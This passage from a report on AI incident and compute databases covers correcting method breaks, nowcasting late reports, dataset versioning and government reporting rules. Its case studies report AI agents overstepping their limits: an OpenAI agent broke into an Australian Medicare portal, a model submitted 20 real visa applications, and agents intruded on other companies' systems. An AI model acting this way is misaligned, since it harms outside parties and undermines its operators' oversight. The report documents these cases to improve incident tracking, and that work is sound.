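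Climate researchers have routinely corrected artificial breaks in temperature records for more than a decade. Chan et al. report that existing estimates of average land temperatures between 1880 and 1940 still differ by up to 0.2 degrees, because researchers disagree about the size of the adjustments.

### Splicing with a period of double running

The Global Terrorism Database changed its method in spring 2012 without a way to measure the effect. Its owner, START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, took over data collection from outside contractors. The number of news sources used for a year's attacks rose from about 300 to more than 1,500, and the number of recorded attacks also rose.

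Some of that increase was real. Recorded attacks in Nigeria rose from 173 in 2011 to 597 in 2012 as the armed group Boko Haram grew. START concluded that directly comparing the two years probably overstates the worldwide increase, but it could not say by how much. If the old method had continued through 2012, the difference between the two counts would have given an estimate. Maintainers of AI databases who change their method should therefore run the old one alongside the new one before dropping it.

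Double running makes it possible to splice the two series. If the old method finds 100 incidents in 2025 and the new one finds 250, the conversion factor is 2.5. Multiplying every earlier year's count by 2.5 puts the whole series on the new scale, so a count of 60 becomes 150.

The factor is an estimate. Suppose the new method finds 250 incidents and the old method finds a random 40% of them. Chance alone would then give a 95% interval for the factor of about 2.2 to 2.9. A longer overlap narrows this range and makes the factor less likely to reflect one unusual year.

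A longer overlap doesn't help if the mix of incidents was different in earlier years. Suppose that the old method was good at finding car crashes but poor at finding deepfakes:

| | Old method, 2022 | Old method, 2025 | New method, 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 56 | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Deepfakes | 4 | 20 | 150 | 7.5 |
| All incidents | 60 | 100 | 250 | 2.5 |

A single factor gives an estimate of 150 incidents for 2022 and apparent growth of 1.7-fold by 2025. Separate factors give 56 × 1.25 + 4 × 7.5 = 100 incidents and 2.5-fold growth. The single factor is too high for 2022 because it comes from a year with far more deepfakes.

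Separate factors are better but can be unreliable when a category has few incidents. Each deepfake incident that the old method happened to find in 2022 adds 7.5 incidents to the estimate, so finding two more or two fewer would change the estimate by 15. If the old method had found none, the estimate would be zero whatever the factor. Small categories may therefore need to be combined, or reported with a warning instead of a corrected value.

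Astronomers had the same problem with the sunspot number, a measure of solar activity that goes back to 1700. Rudolf Wolf, who created it, and his assistant Alfred Wolfer observed the Sun in parallel for 17 years. Wolfer counted more spots, and he used the overlap to work out that his counts would match Wolf's if multiplied by 0.6.

A later change had no such overlap. In 1947 the observatory in Zürich began systematically counting large spots as more than one, up to a maximum of five. *The new Sunspot Number* (Clette and Lefèvre, 2015) describes how researchers corrected for this decades afterwards. Comparisons with other solar records gave estimates of the resulting inflation that ranged from 12% to 25%, partly because those records also had breaks. Observers in Locarno, Switzerland, still used the 1947 rule, so its effect could be tested more directly. Researchers recounted 3,661 days of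 Locarno's sunspot drawings without the extra weight for large spots, and the observers also began counting the same spots both ways.

The correction factor depended on solar activity. It was close to 1 when the Sun had few, mostly small spots, and levelled off at about 1.18 once the sunspot number passed 50. Clette and Lefèvre used a factor that varied with the sunspot number below 50 and a constant one above it, because a single factor would have overcorrected the quiet years. For AI incidents, the equivalent check is to calculate the factor separately for quiet and busy months, and for each type of harm, before applying it to earlier data.

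### Re-coding the whole archive

A database team can apply the new method to every old report instead of multiplying old totals. This works even when the mix of incidents changes, and it produces real records that users can inspect, whereas splicing produces only adjusted totals. It takes more work, though language models have reduced that work, and it depends on what the archive contains.

START corrected a break in its terrorism database by hand before its 2012 change. The first part of the database, covering 1970 to 1997, came from a private security company that used a broader definition of terrorism than the one used for later years. According to START's *Data Collection Methodology*, 17 trained coders reviewed all of these incidents between April and December 2008. They filled in the newer fields where they could and removed events that did not meet the newer definition.

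This made the definition consistent, but not the way reports were collected. The company had gathered its reports as events happened, whereas researchers collected those for 1998 to 2007 largely in retrospect, when some news sources had disappeared. START still warns users about breaks at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at the start of 2012. The records for 1993 were lost before START received the data, and re-coding could not restore them. AIM's re-annotation has the same weakness if it covers only the entries that the old classifiers accepted.

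Researchers can sometimes fill gaps by checking other sources. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is re-examining old Atlantic hurricane seasons using records from ships, weather stations, aircraft and satellites. For 1966 to 1970 alone, it found 14 tropical storms missing from the database. In 2022, it upgraded a 1944 hurricane to the highest category because a researcher had rediscovered a ship's logs.

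Storms that no ship met left no ship records to recover, so other researchers have estimated how many were missed. Vecchi and Knutson, in *Estimating Annual Numbers of Atlantic Hurricanes Missing from the HURDAT Database*, compared the tracks of satellite-era storms with the positions of ships in earlier years. They counted a storm as missed if it would have reached neither land nor enough ships. In the raw record, the annual number of hurricanes rose by 1.4 per century between 1878 and 2008. With the estimated missing storms added, it fell by 1.0 per century, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero.

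*Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century* (Vecchi, Landsea and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 1851–2019. It estimated that observers missed about three hurricanes a year between 1860 and 1880, and again found that most of the recorded long-term increase disappeared after correcting for these missed storms.

Emanuel (2021), in *Atlantic tropical cyclones downscaled from climate reanalyses show increasing activity*, objects that this kind of correction assumes past storms resembled recent ones, and so would shrink a real trend. He instead simulated storms from reconstructions of past climate, based mainly on sea temperature and air pressure. His results also indicate that the early record is missing storms, but they show a clear increase in Atlantic hurricanes. The disagreement is a good reason to keep recorded events and estimated missing ones in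 separate columns, so that users can see whether a trend depends on the correction.

The ship-track method would be risky for AI incidents. An analyst could estimate how many of the incidents of 2026 the news sources of 2019 would have covered. But this would assume that 2019 had the same kinds of incident as 2026, including convincing voice clones and agents that break into other companies' systems. The estimate for 2019 would include many harms that were barely possible then, which would hide much of the real growth.

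### Would pairwise correction work for AI incidents?

Incident databases meet few of the conditions for pairwise correction. Menne and Williams try to find seven neighbours and require at least three estimates for an adjustment. AIM has only two broad neighbours, AIID and AIAAIC. The MIT tracker does not count as a third because it reuses AIID's reports. Narrower harms may have one neighbour or none.

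The three databases are also not independent, because they all rely on the press. A wave of media interest could raise their counts together. Comparing the databases cancels out changes they share, so this artificial rise would go undetected and remain in every series. Real changes can also look like breaks. If deepfakes spread quickly and AIM covers them better than AIID does, the gap between their counts widens even though neither database has changed its method.

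Incident databases also have short histories. AIM's current method completed its first 24 months only in November 2026, while the artificial temperature records in the test ran for 100 years. In that test, drifts lasting two years or less were almost impossible to tell from sudden steps, and the software adjusted them as if they were steps. A new AI tool can turn a rare harm into a common one in less than two years, so automatic correction could remove changes that an incident database is meant to detect.

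Parts of the approach still apply to incident databases. Analysts can compare two databases and look for steps in the ratio between them, rather than the difference, because incident counts tend to grow by multiples. They can check each step against a dated log of method changes. They can also test their procedure on artificial data. For example, they can simulate a harm that doubles every year, add a 2.5-fold break and a few bursts of publicity, and measure how often the procedure removes the break without removing the growth.

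Climate scientists adjust for steps that have no documented cause, because comparisons with many neighbouring stations show the same steps. With AI incidents, it is safer to correct a step only when its date matches a known change in method and its size has been measured by re-coding incidents or running the old and new methods in parallel. Other steps can stay in the series with a flag.

### A disputed break in the deepfake series

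A break in a series can be hard to date and even harder to explain. Abraham and colleagues, for example, analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. When they adjusted the count for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, the main shift moved to March 2022. They conclude that the underlying risk rose about a year before the raw count did.

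To make the adjustment, they first modelled the expected number of incidents each month using worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", a smooth trend over time and their index of GitHub bookmarks. They then compared the actual counts with the expected ones and used an algorithm called PELT to divide the result into periods with different average levels. PELT penalizes each additional break, so a higher penalty produces fewer breaks.

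The date is uncertain because AIID averaged only 0.7 deepfake incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, or about ten in total. The date also depends on the settings. With a lower penalty, PELT puts one break at the start of October 2021 and another in January 2023. The second break takes the series well above its average and coincides with the surge in the raw count. In a separate check, changing how quickly old GitHub bookmarks lose their weight put the main break in either September 2021 or February 2022.

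Another setting controls how much random variation the model allows for. The value that fitted the counts best left too little variation in the adjusted series for PELT to work with, so Abraham and colleagues chose a different one. They report that the shift from a low to a high level appears with either value, which is better evidence for the shift than for its exact date.

The media adjustment is also shaky. In the model, a large rise in Google searches is associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is not statistically significant. Causation probably runs both ways, since people search for "deepfake" after a famous case such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, so adjusting for searches can remove part of a real increase. The researchers accept that no adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from contributors looking harder for them.

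The paper's explanation for March 2022 doesn't fit well either. It attributes the shift to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its own list of tools dates Roop's "viral explosion" to 2023. Without a documented cause, it is safer to conclude only that the level rose at some point between September 2021 and January 2023, possibly in part because reporting changed.

AIID's editors could test whether the 2023 surge in deepfake incidents was real by searching the press archives for 2021 and 2022 with the same effort and search terms they use for deepfakes today. If they found dozens of incidents the database had missed, much of the surge would be due to a change in how incidents were collected. If they found only a few, the surge would more likely be real, at least among deepfakes that reached the news.

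## Publishing early figures and a revised series

The latest part of an incident series can mislead even if the database never changes its method. Recent months almost always show fewer incidents than earlier ones because many of their incidents are not yet in the database. A team could wait a year or two for the missing incidents to be added, but regulators would then have no current figures. Weather services, conflict researchers and seismologists instead publish an early version soon after the events and a reviewed one later.

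### How late incidents arrive

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The government announced the breach on 24 September (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the earlier dates given below, which come from documents that a minister later tabled in parliament.

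| Date in Australia | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 4 |
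| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 4 |
| 24 September | The public hears of it | 5 |

A news-based count of June's incidents would have missed the Medicare portal breach for 97 days. More than half of that time passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, which it found by searching through "billions" of past agent runs. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the 29 days between discovery and the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also concedes that it should have handled its response better.

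Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in California. The difference doesn't matter here, but an event early on 1 July in Canberra would fall in June for a Californian company. A database therefore needs a rule on time zones, and the local time where the harm occurred is a sensible choice.

Abraham and colleagues measured how long two kinds of incident in AIID took to appear in a report. The mean delay was 170 days for self-driving incidents and 17 days for deepfakes after 2021. The median for deepfakes was one day, and the curve that the researchers fitted to the self-driving delays implies a median of about 17 days. Self-driving incidents therefore took 10 times as long by the mean and about 17 times as long by the median. Comparing the self-driving mean with the deepfake median would exaggerate the difference.

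In both groups the mean is far above the median, so most reports appear quickly and a few take months or years. The true delays are probably longer. Abraham and colleagues discarded delays of more than five years, along with reports dated before the event. They also measured only the time until the report was published, and AIID's editors may add the incident much later. The wrongful arrest in Maryland, an extreme example, entered AIID about five years after it happened.

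### Early and final versions in other fields

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 that combines observations with a forecasting model. It releases a preliminary version, ERA5T, five days behind real time and the final version after two to three months.

The early and final versions of ERA5 are normally the same. They first differed in autumn 2021, after faulty snow readings from Central Asia had entered the model. Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* explains that ECMWF could correct the fault in the final version because it had not yet been released. The versions differed again for July to October 2024 because of unrepresentative snow readings from the Alps.

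EMD, a company that makes software for planning wind farms, measured the effect on wind speeds both times. Ahsbahs, Thøgersen and Sørensen (2021) found that monthly averages changed by about 0.1 metres per second in the 2021 case, while individual readings changed by as much as 10 to 15 metres per second. EMD's customer notice for the later case, *Important* (2024), gives typical monthly differences below 0.1 metres per second and individual differences of up to 10. The early data were therefore safe to use for average wind, but not for studying a particular storm.

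Conflict data change more between versions. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University, publishes a yearly dataset of deadly violence that its staff have checked event by event. *Introducing the UCDP Candidate Events Dataset* (Hegre, Croicu and colleagues, 2020) presents a monthly release of events that will probably qualify for the yearly dataset. UCDP extracts these data on the 20th of every month (Högbladh, 2026, *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*). Some candidates never enter the yearly dataset, which also gains events that the monthly releases lacked, according to a codebook passage quoted in University of Lille's *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset (GED) (v. 22.0.6)*.

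Seismologists wait longest for reviewed figures. The US Geological Survey posts automatic locations and magnitudes within minutes of a large earthquake, and its analysts then refine them. The International Seismological Centre in Britain gathers readings from stations around the world and publishes its reviewed bulletin about two years after the events.

Early counts of AI incidents, like those of conflict events, are incomplete and will nearly always rise. Preliminary ERA5 weather data, by contrast, already cover the whole globe, and a later correction can move a value up or down. Readers of an early incident count therefore need an estimate of how far it will rise as well as a "provisional" label.

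### Nowcasting with a reporting triangle

A nowcast is an estimate of a recent count that allows for late reports. Epidemiologists use nowcasts for disease cases, and insurers have long used the same arithmetic for claims. The calculation starts from a reporting triangle, a table that counts events by the month they happened and how long they took to record. The triangle below contains invented counts as of the end of June. Each column gives the running total a fixed time after the month ended.

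| Month of incident | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 4 months | After 5 months | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 45 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| February | 36 | 51 | 62 | 68 | | 72 |
| March | 33 | 52 | 60 | | | 68 |
| April | 37 | 54 | | | | 73 |
| May | 40 | | | | | 80 |

The nowcast for May takes three steps:

1. Work out how much counts usually grow from one column to the next, using only months that have reached both columns. Between one and two months, the growth is (45 + 51 + 52 + 54) / (30 + 36 + 33 + 37) = 1.49. The later ratios are 1.19, 1.08 and 1.05.
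2. Multiply all the growth that May still has ahead of it. The four ratios give a factor of about 2.0, which means that half of a month's incidents are usually on record one month after it ends.
3. Multiply the 40 incidents recorded so far by 2.0, which gives 80.

The nowcasts rise from 60 in January to 80 in May. But the latest available counts fall from 68 for February to 40 for May, so a newspaper using them might report that incidents had dropped by 40%.

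The triangle compares months at the same age, which avoids a bias toward short delays. Averaging the delays of all incidents recorded so far, though simpler, gives a factor that is too low, because by the end of June the database can hold only those May incidents that had short delays.

The estimate of 80 needs an interval. If each incident independently has a 50% chance of being on record after a month, 40 recorded incidents give a 95% interval of about 64 to 99 for the total. The 50% is also an estimate. If the share on record after a month has usually been between 40% and 60%, the interval widens to roughly 60 to 107. This range is enough to conclude that May was probably not a quiet month, but not that it was worse than April.

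Doubling the early count doesn't help when a category has no recorded incidents yet, because the estimate stays at zero. If five incidents had happened, the chance that none was on record after a month would be about 3%, but two or three cases of a rare harm could easily be missing. Small databases should nowcast their total and perhaps their largest categories, and publish the rest as raw counts with a warning.

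A nowcast also covers only incidents that will eventually enter the database. It does nothing about harms that nobody will ever report.

### When the delays change

The method assumes that reports will arrive with the same delays as in the past. If editors start using software that finds articles faster, 80% of incidents might be recorded after a month instead of 50%. If 40 incidents were recorded by then, the true total would be 50, but the old factor of two would give 80. The error is greatest just after the software is introduced.

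The next month's data can show whether reporting delays have changed. Under the old pattern, May's count should rise from 40 to about 59 in its second month. If it rises only to 44, the delays have probably shortened. The team can then calculate the ratios from recent months alone, so that they adapt faster but are based on fewer incidents. A known change, such as a new reporting law, is a good reason to start a fresh triangle and publish only raw counts for the first few months.

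Batches of old cases cause the opposite problem. If a company searched its logs in June and disclosed 30 incidents from February, February's latest count would jump from 68 to 98. The growth ratio between three and four months would rise from 1.08 to 1.34, which would raise May's nowcast from 80 to 99 without any new information about May.

The Medicare breach came to light through this kind of search, so the problem does occur in practice. Editors can mark every incident that came from a batch disclosure. Analysts then leave these incidents out when they calculate the ratios, and add them afterwards to the months in which they happened. They also set aside batches of recent cases before scaling up recent counts. If 20 of May's 40 incidents came from one company's full search of its logs, only the other 20 need doubling, and the nowcast is 60 instead of 80.

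Abraham and colleagues applied a nowcast to AIID's deepfake incidents. They found that 97.7% of those after 2021 were reported within four months, so they adjusted the last four months of the series, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. A factor of five is hard to justify from their own data on reporting delays. If half of all deepfake incidents are reported within a day, about half of a month's incidents should already be counted when the month ends, so the factor should be roughly two at most. A larger factor would make sense if AIID's editors took weeks to add the reports, but the delay data don't include that step. The correction also assumes that delays stay constant, and they leave changing delays to future work.

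### Vintages and fair tests of forecasts

Economists have the most experience with figures that change after publication. Statistical offices revise estimates of national output for years, as tax records and larger surveys come in. Today's figures for 1990 therefore differ from those available in 1990. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, reconstructed the main US series as they stood in each quarter since 1965, and each of these dated versions is called a vintage.

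Vintages matter most for testing forecasts. The table shows invented counts of models above a compute threshold in four January vintages of one database.

| Release year | January 2024 vintage | January 2025 vintage | January 2026 vintage | January 2027 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 2024 | | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| 2025 | | | 40 | 60 |

A simple forecasting rule is that next year's growth rate will equal last year's. An analyst who tests the rule in 2027, using the latest vintage, sees 16 models for 2023 and 32 for 2024. The rule predicts 64 for 2025, close to the 60 on record. But a forecaster in January 2025 would have seen 15 models for 2023 and 20 for 2024, and the rule would have predicted about 27, less than half of the 60 later recorded.

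The test is unfair because it gives the forecaster information that arrived two years later. A fair test runs each method on the version of the database available when the forecast was due. Old versions can also improve the forecast. By January 2025, the 2023 models had had a year longer than the 2024 models to enter the database, so that month's counts for the two years aren't comparable. The first counts published for each year are comparable, and they doubled from 10 for 2023 to 20 for 2024. If the count doubles again, the first count for 2025 will be 40.

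The forecaster also has to specify which published figure the forecast is for. A prediction of 40 for 2025 matches the figure in the January 2026 vintage exactly but is a third lower than the figure in the next vintage.

### Late additions to compute data

Compute databases change because researchers add models long after release and revise the estimates for models already listed. Late additions nearly always raise a count, but a revised estimate can raise or lower it. If a developer's disclosure raises the estimate for a 2024 model from 8×10²⁴ to 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, the number of 2024 models above 10²⁵ FLOP goes up by one even though no model was added.

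Epoch AI notes that developers often release a model some time after training it. Its projections for 2030 depend heavily on whether such delays caused the slight fall in notable models with known compute since 2021. In the median scenario, Epoch AI extends the 18% annual growth since 2010. In the aggressive scenario, it attributes the whole fall to reporting lag and instead extends the 25% annual growth from 2010 to 2021, which nearly doubles the projected number of models in 2030.

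Yearly snapshots would help to show whether late additions explain the fall. Anyone could count the models from 2019 that were in the dataset in early 2020 and those added afterwards, then do the same for later years to build a reporting triangle. If the additions were too few to explain the fall, either the number of notable models had really dropped or developers had become more secretive.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The projection includes models released by then but added to the notable-models dataset later, however long that takes. A count in January 2027 will miss some models from late 2026 and others whose compute nobody has yet estimated, so it can give only a provisional score. A count two years later would be fairer. To compare the projection with a rival method, an analyst should give that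 method the dataset as it stood when the projection was published.

Outsiders can compare early figures with revised ones only if somebody kept a copy of the earlier data. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't list changes to compute values, so a user who gets different growth rates from two downloads has to compare the files row by row to find out why.

### A workable release schedule

An incident or compute database can meet most of these needs with five products:

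| Product | How often | Contents | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional series | Monthly | Count so far, nowcast and interval for the latest 12 months | Regulators, fraud teams and others watching for new harms |
| Settled series | Yearly | Incidents recorded within 12 months of happening | Journalists and researchers describing trends over several years |
| Dated snapshot | Monthly | The whole dataset, which nobody alters afterwards | Forecasters, and researchers repeating an earlier analysis |
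| Revision log | At every change | Old value, new value, date and reason | Anyone whose results differ between snapshots |
| Revision statistics | Yearly | How far the provisional figures moved | Anyone deciding how much to rely on a provisional figure |

The settled series needs a fixed cut-off because older years have had longer to collect late reports. If a database records 100 incidents from each year within 12 months and adds five more every year after that, at the end of 2026 it will hold 125 incidents from 2020 and 100 from 2025. This would look like a 20% fall even though nothing had changed. Counting only incidents recorded within 12 months gives 100 for both years.

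Incidents reported after the cut-off should still appear, in a separate column beside the settled count. They show whether the cut-off is working. If late additions shrink from 20% of the settled count to 5%, reports are probably arriving faster, which may account for some of the growth in the settled series.

The right cut-off depends on the type of harm. A four-month cut-off would capture nearly all the deepfakes that AIID eventually records, if editors add them promptly. For self-driving incidents, Abraham and colleagues put the 95th percentile of delays at six months, but their fitted curve implies that only about 82% of reports arrive by then and 88% within a year. An average delay of 170 days is also hard to reconcile with 95% of reports arriving within six months. Twelve months is a reasonable cut-off for all incidents because it allows one rule for the whole database. A compute database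 might need 24 months, since a model can take years to receive the citations that make it notable.

"Settled" means the team no longer adds late incidents to the count, but it will still have to correct mistakes. When a settled figure changes, the team should publish the corrected figure under a new version number and leave the old file online.

Snapshots are useful only if nobody overwrites them. ECMWF replaces each preliminary month of ERA5 with the final version after about two months, so users can repeat a calculation on the early data only if they saved a copy. Incident database files are small enough to keep every snapshot. Researchers already use dated copies of AIID. Russo and colleagues used a copy from October 2024, and Abraham and colleagues used the 1,200 incidents on record on 13 October 2025.

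A revision log can be a plain table. In these examples, the Medicare dates are real and the rest is invented:

| Date of change | Record | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2026 | Medicare portal breach, 19 June | None | New incident | Late report, from a company's log search |
| 2 October 2026 | Incidents 210 and 245 | Two incidents | One incident | Duplicate |
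| 9 October 2026 | Compute of Model A | 8×10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP | Developer published its total |
| 1 November 2026 | Harm type of 60 incidents | Old codes | New codes | Change of method |

A log that gives each revision a reason from a short standard list lets users distinguish late reports from corrections and from changes of method, which need the treatment described in the previous section. With such a log, users could have seen why the OECD's monitor lost about 581 entries in three days in September 2026.

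Large revisions also call for a notice in plain language. The notice ECMWF (2021) sent users about the faulty snow readings is a good model. It named the cause and the months affected, warned that most values would change slightly worldwide, and told users when to download the data again and how to check whether they had the preliminary version.

Revision statistics compare each provisional figure with the settled one. If a team's nowcasts for three months were 80, 75 and 60, and the settled counts were 76, 81 and 63, the revisions are −4, +6 and +3. The average revision is +1.7, so the nowcasts were slightly low overall. Ignoring signs, the average is 4.3, which is the error a reader should expect in a typical month. Teams should report both averages, because large errors in opposite directions can leave the signed average near zero.

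The team should also check that its 95% intervals contain the settled count in about 23 of 24 months. If they contain it in only 15, they are too narrow and the team should widen them. These comparisons are fair only if the nowcast estimates the same quantity as the settled series, here the number of incidents recorded within 12 months.

### What it costs a small team

Reviewing records takes by far the most work. Human coders at UCDP assess about 50,000 news reports a year and code 10,000 to 12,000 events from them. At two minutes per report, the initial assessment alone would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

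AI incident databases are much smaller. At its mid-2026 rate, AIID adds about 600 entries a year. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes before it enters the settled series would take 150 hours, or about four working weeks. A team without that much time could review every severe incident and a random sample of the rest, then publish the sample's error rate.

The other steps take less work. A script can save a snapshot every month and compare it with the last one to produce most of the revision log, and editors can then fill in the reasons. Nowcasting takes a few days to set up, but it needs at least a year or two of records showing both when each incident happened and when it entered the database. Teams that don't yet store the entry date should start now, and can publish raw counts marked "incomplete" until they have enough history.

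If a team can produce only one of the five products, it should choose the snapshots, because it can't recover a version that it has overwritten. It can write a nowcasting script in any later year, and it can use the old files to work out how past figures changed.

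## Sharing records between authorities, companies and public databases

Snapshots and revision logs keep a single database internally consistent. As reporting laws take effect, however, more incidents will be reported to authorities that keep the records confidential. Public databases may include the same events from news coverage or miss them entirely, so counting incidents across countries requires combining records that their holders can't freely share.

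### Where a mandatory report goes

Once their duties begin, providers of high-risk systems in the EU will report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. That authority must inform the European Commission. If the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already report to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. All these recipients must follow confidentiality rules, and none has to publish the reports.

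The AI Office can act on the notifications it receives. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Office judged OpenAI's notification about the Hugging Face intrusion insufficient and opened an investigation.

In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites both developers and members of the public to use the portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

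From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. These summaries will be hard to use for tracking trends. Each covers the incidents the office has reviewed since the last summary, so an incident from March 2027 that officials review in January 2028 would be counted in the first summary after that review. The number of incidents could also rise because the office decided to review more reports from the public. It may start near zero because, according to Fischer and Presta, no AI agent's escape has yet clearly met the legal definition.

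SB 53 could also make California's yearly counts hard to compare. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent if its reporting standards are about as strict as California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and that rule need not require any report to California. If the office received 20 reports in 2028 and half of them went to a federal agency instead in 2029, California's count would drop to ten with no change in safety. The summary should therefore give the number of developers that use this option and ideally include their federal reports.

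New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, and the office will issue its own annual reports. If New York and California both publish anonymised totals, outsiders will not be able to tell how many incidents are counted in both.

### Federal reporting in the United States

At the end of November 2026, no federal law clearly required AI companies to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. But the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

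*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends around 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and the task force's vice chair, is responsible for designing a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that he described progress on national reporting standards on 12 November.

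A voluntary channel for sharing incident information already exists. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. These include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The document defines near misses separately.

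Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident, but it would fall far below California's threshold.

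The definition also excludes cases in which an attacker directs the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A criminal's deepfake scam would not count either, because the system did what its user wanted. Federal records of control incidents could therefore be much more detailed than public ones and still cover only a small part of the incidents in AIID. The agencies list a severity score as future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists incident information sharing as future work.

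H.R. 9333, introduced in Congress in mid-June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "security incident" and create a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary measures. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

California may move faster. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report in November recommended wider incident reporting, but the recommendation is still a proposal.

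### Why companies hold back

Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, expected companies and governments to contribute to shared incident records. After eight years they largely have not, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability law. An injured person has to prove harm to win damages, and a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the person's lawyers.

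Technology companies face a growing legal risk. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits are pending. Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. Many companies therefore collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents.

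Prosecutors are another possible audience for these records. The Justice Department told companies on 3 December 2026 that they should be ready to explain their AI tools to prosecutors, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

Other industries offer some evidence that this fear reduces reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The survey measures what doctors say they would do, and a company's lawyers may behave differently. Wei and Heim also cite research indicating that firms facing lawsuits over cyberattacks may deliberately keep fewer records, in which case a reporting duty yields less information.

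### Security first, or a wider duty?

McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents. Governments have shared data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. Collecting evidence of harm from consumer products is more contentious, because it can increase the makers' liability. Once a government has built its capacity, it can try to extend the system to other harms. McGregor also asks governments to label the data clearly as security incidents.

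GovAI and CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind one of AIID's taxonomies, favour a broader start. GovAI also suggests piloting "safe harbours" that protect companies which report early and candidly. CSET's 2024 proposal for a hybrid system combines mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from citizens. Citizen reports matter for harms that a company can't see or would rather not record, such as a wrongful arrest.

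Evidence suggests that mandatory reporting can work. Wei and Heim describe a study of US states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies improved their security. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves also took the encryption key. Closing that loophole was associated with a 13.1% fall in complaints about data breaches.

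Requiring companies to pass on serious complaints from the public would probably bring in more cases than a government portal alone. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, while only 10% had told a government agency.

McGregor's order, with security first, is politically realistic and looks well timed after agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. But security records would contain almost nothing about chatbots and self-harm, or about unfair credit scores. A government that starts with security should use a record format that can already hold these other harms.

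### Seven ways in which reporting systems differ

Before linking records, analysts need to know how each system obtained them. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven dimensions, which the table applies to a legal duty, a voluntary government system and a public database.

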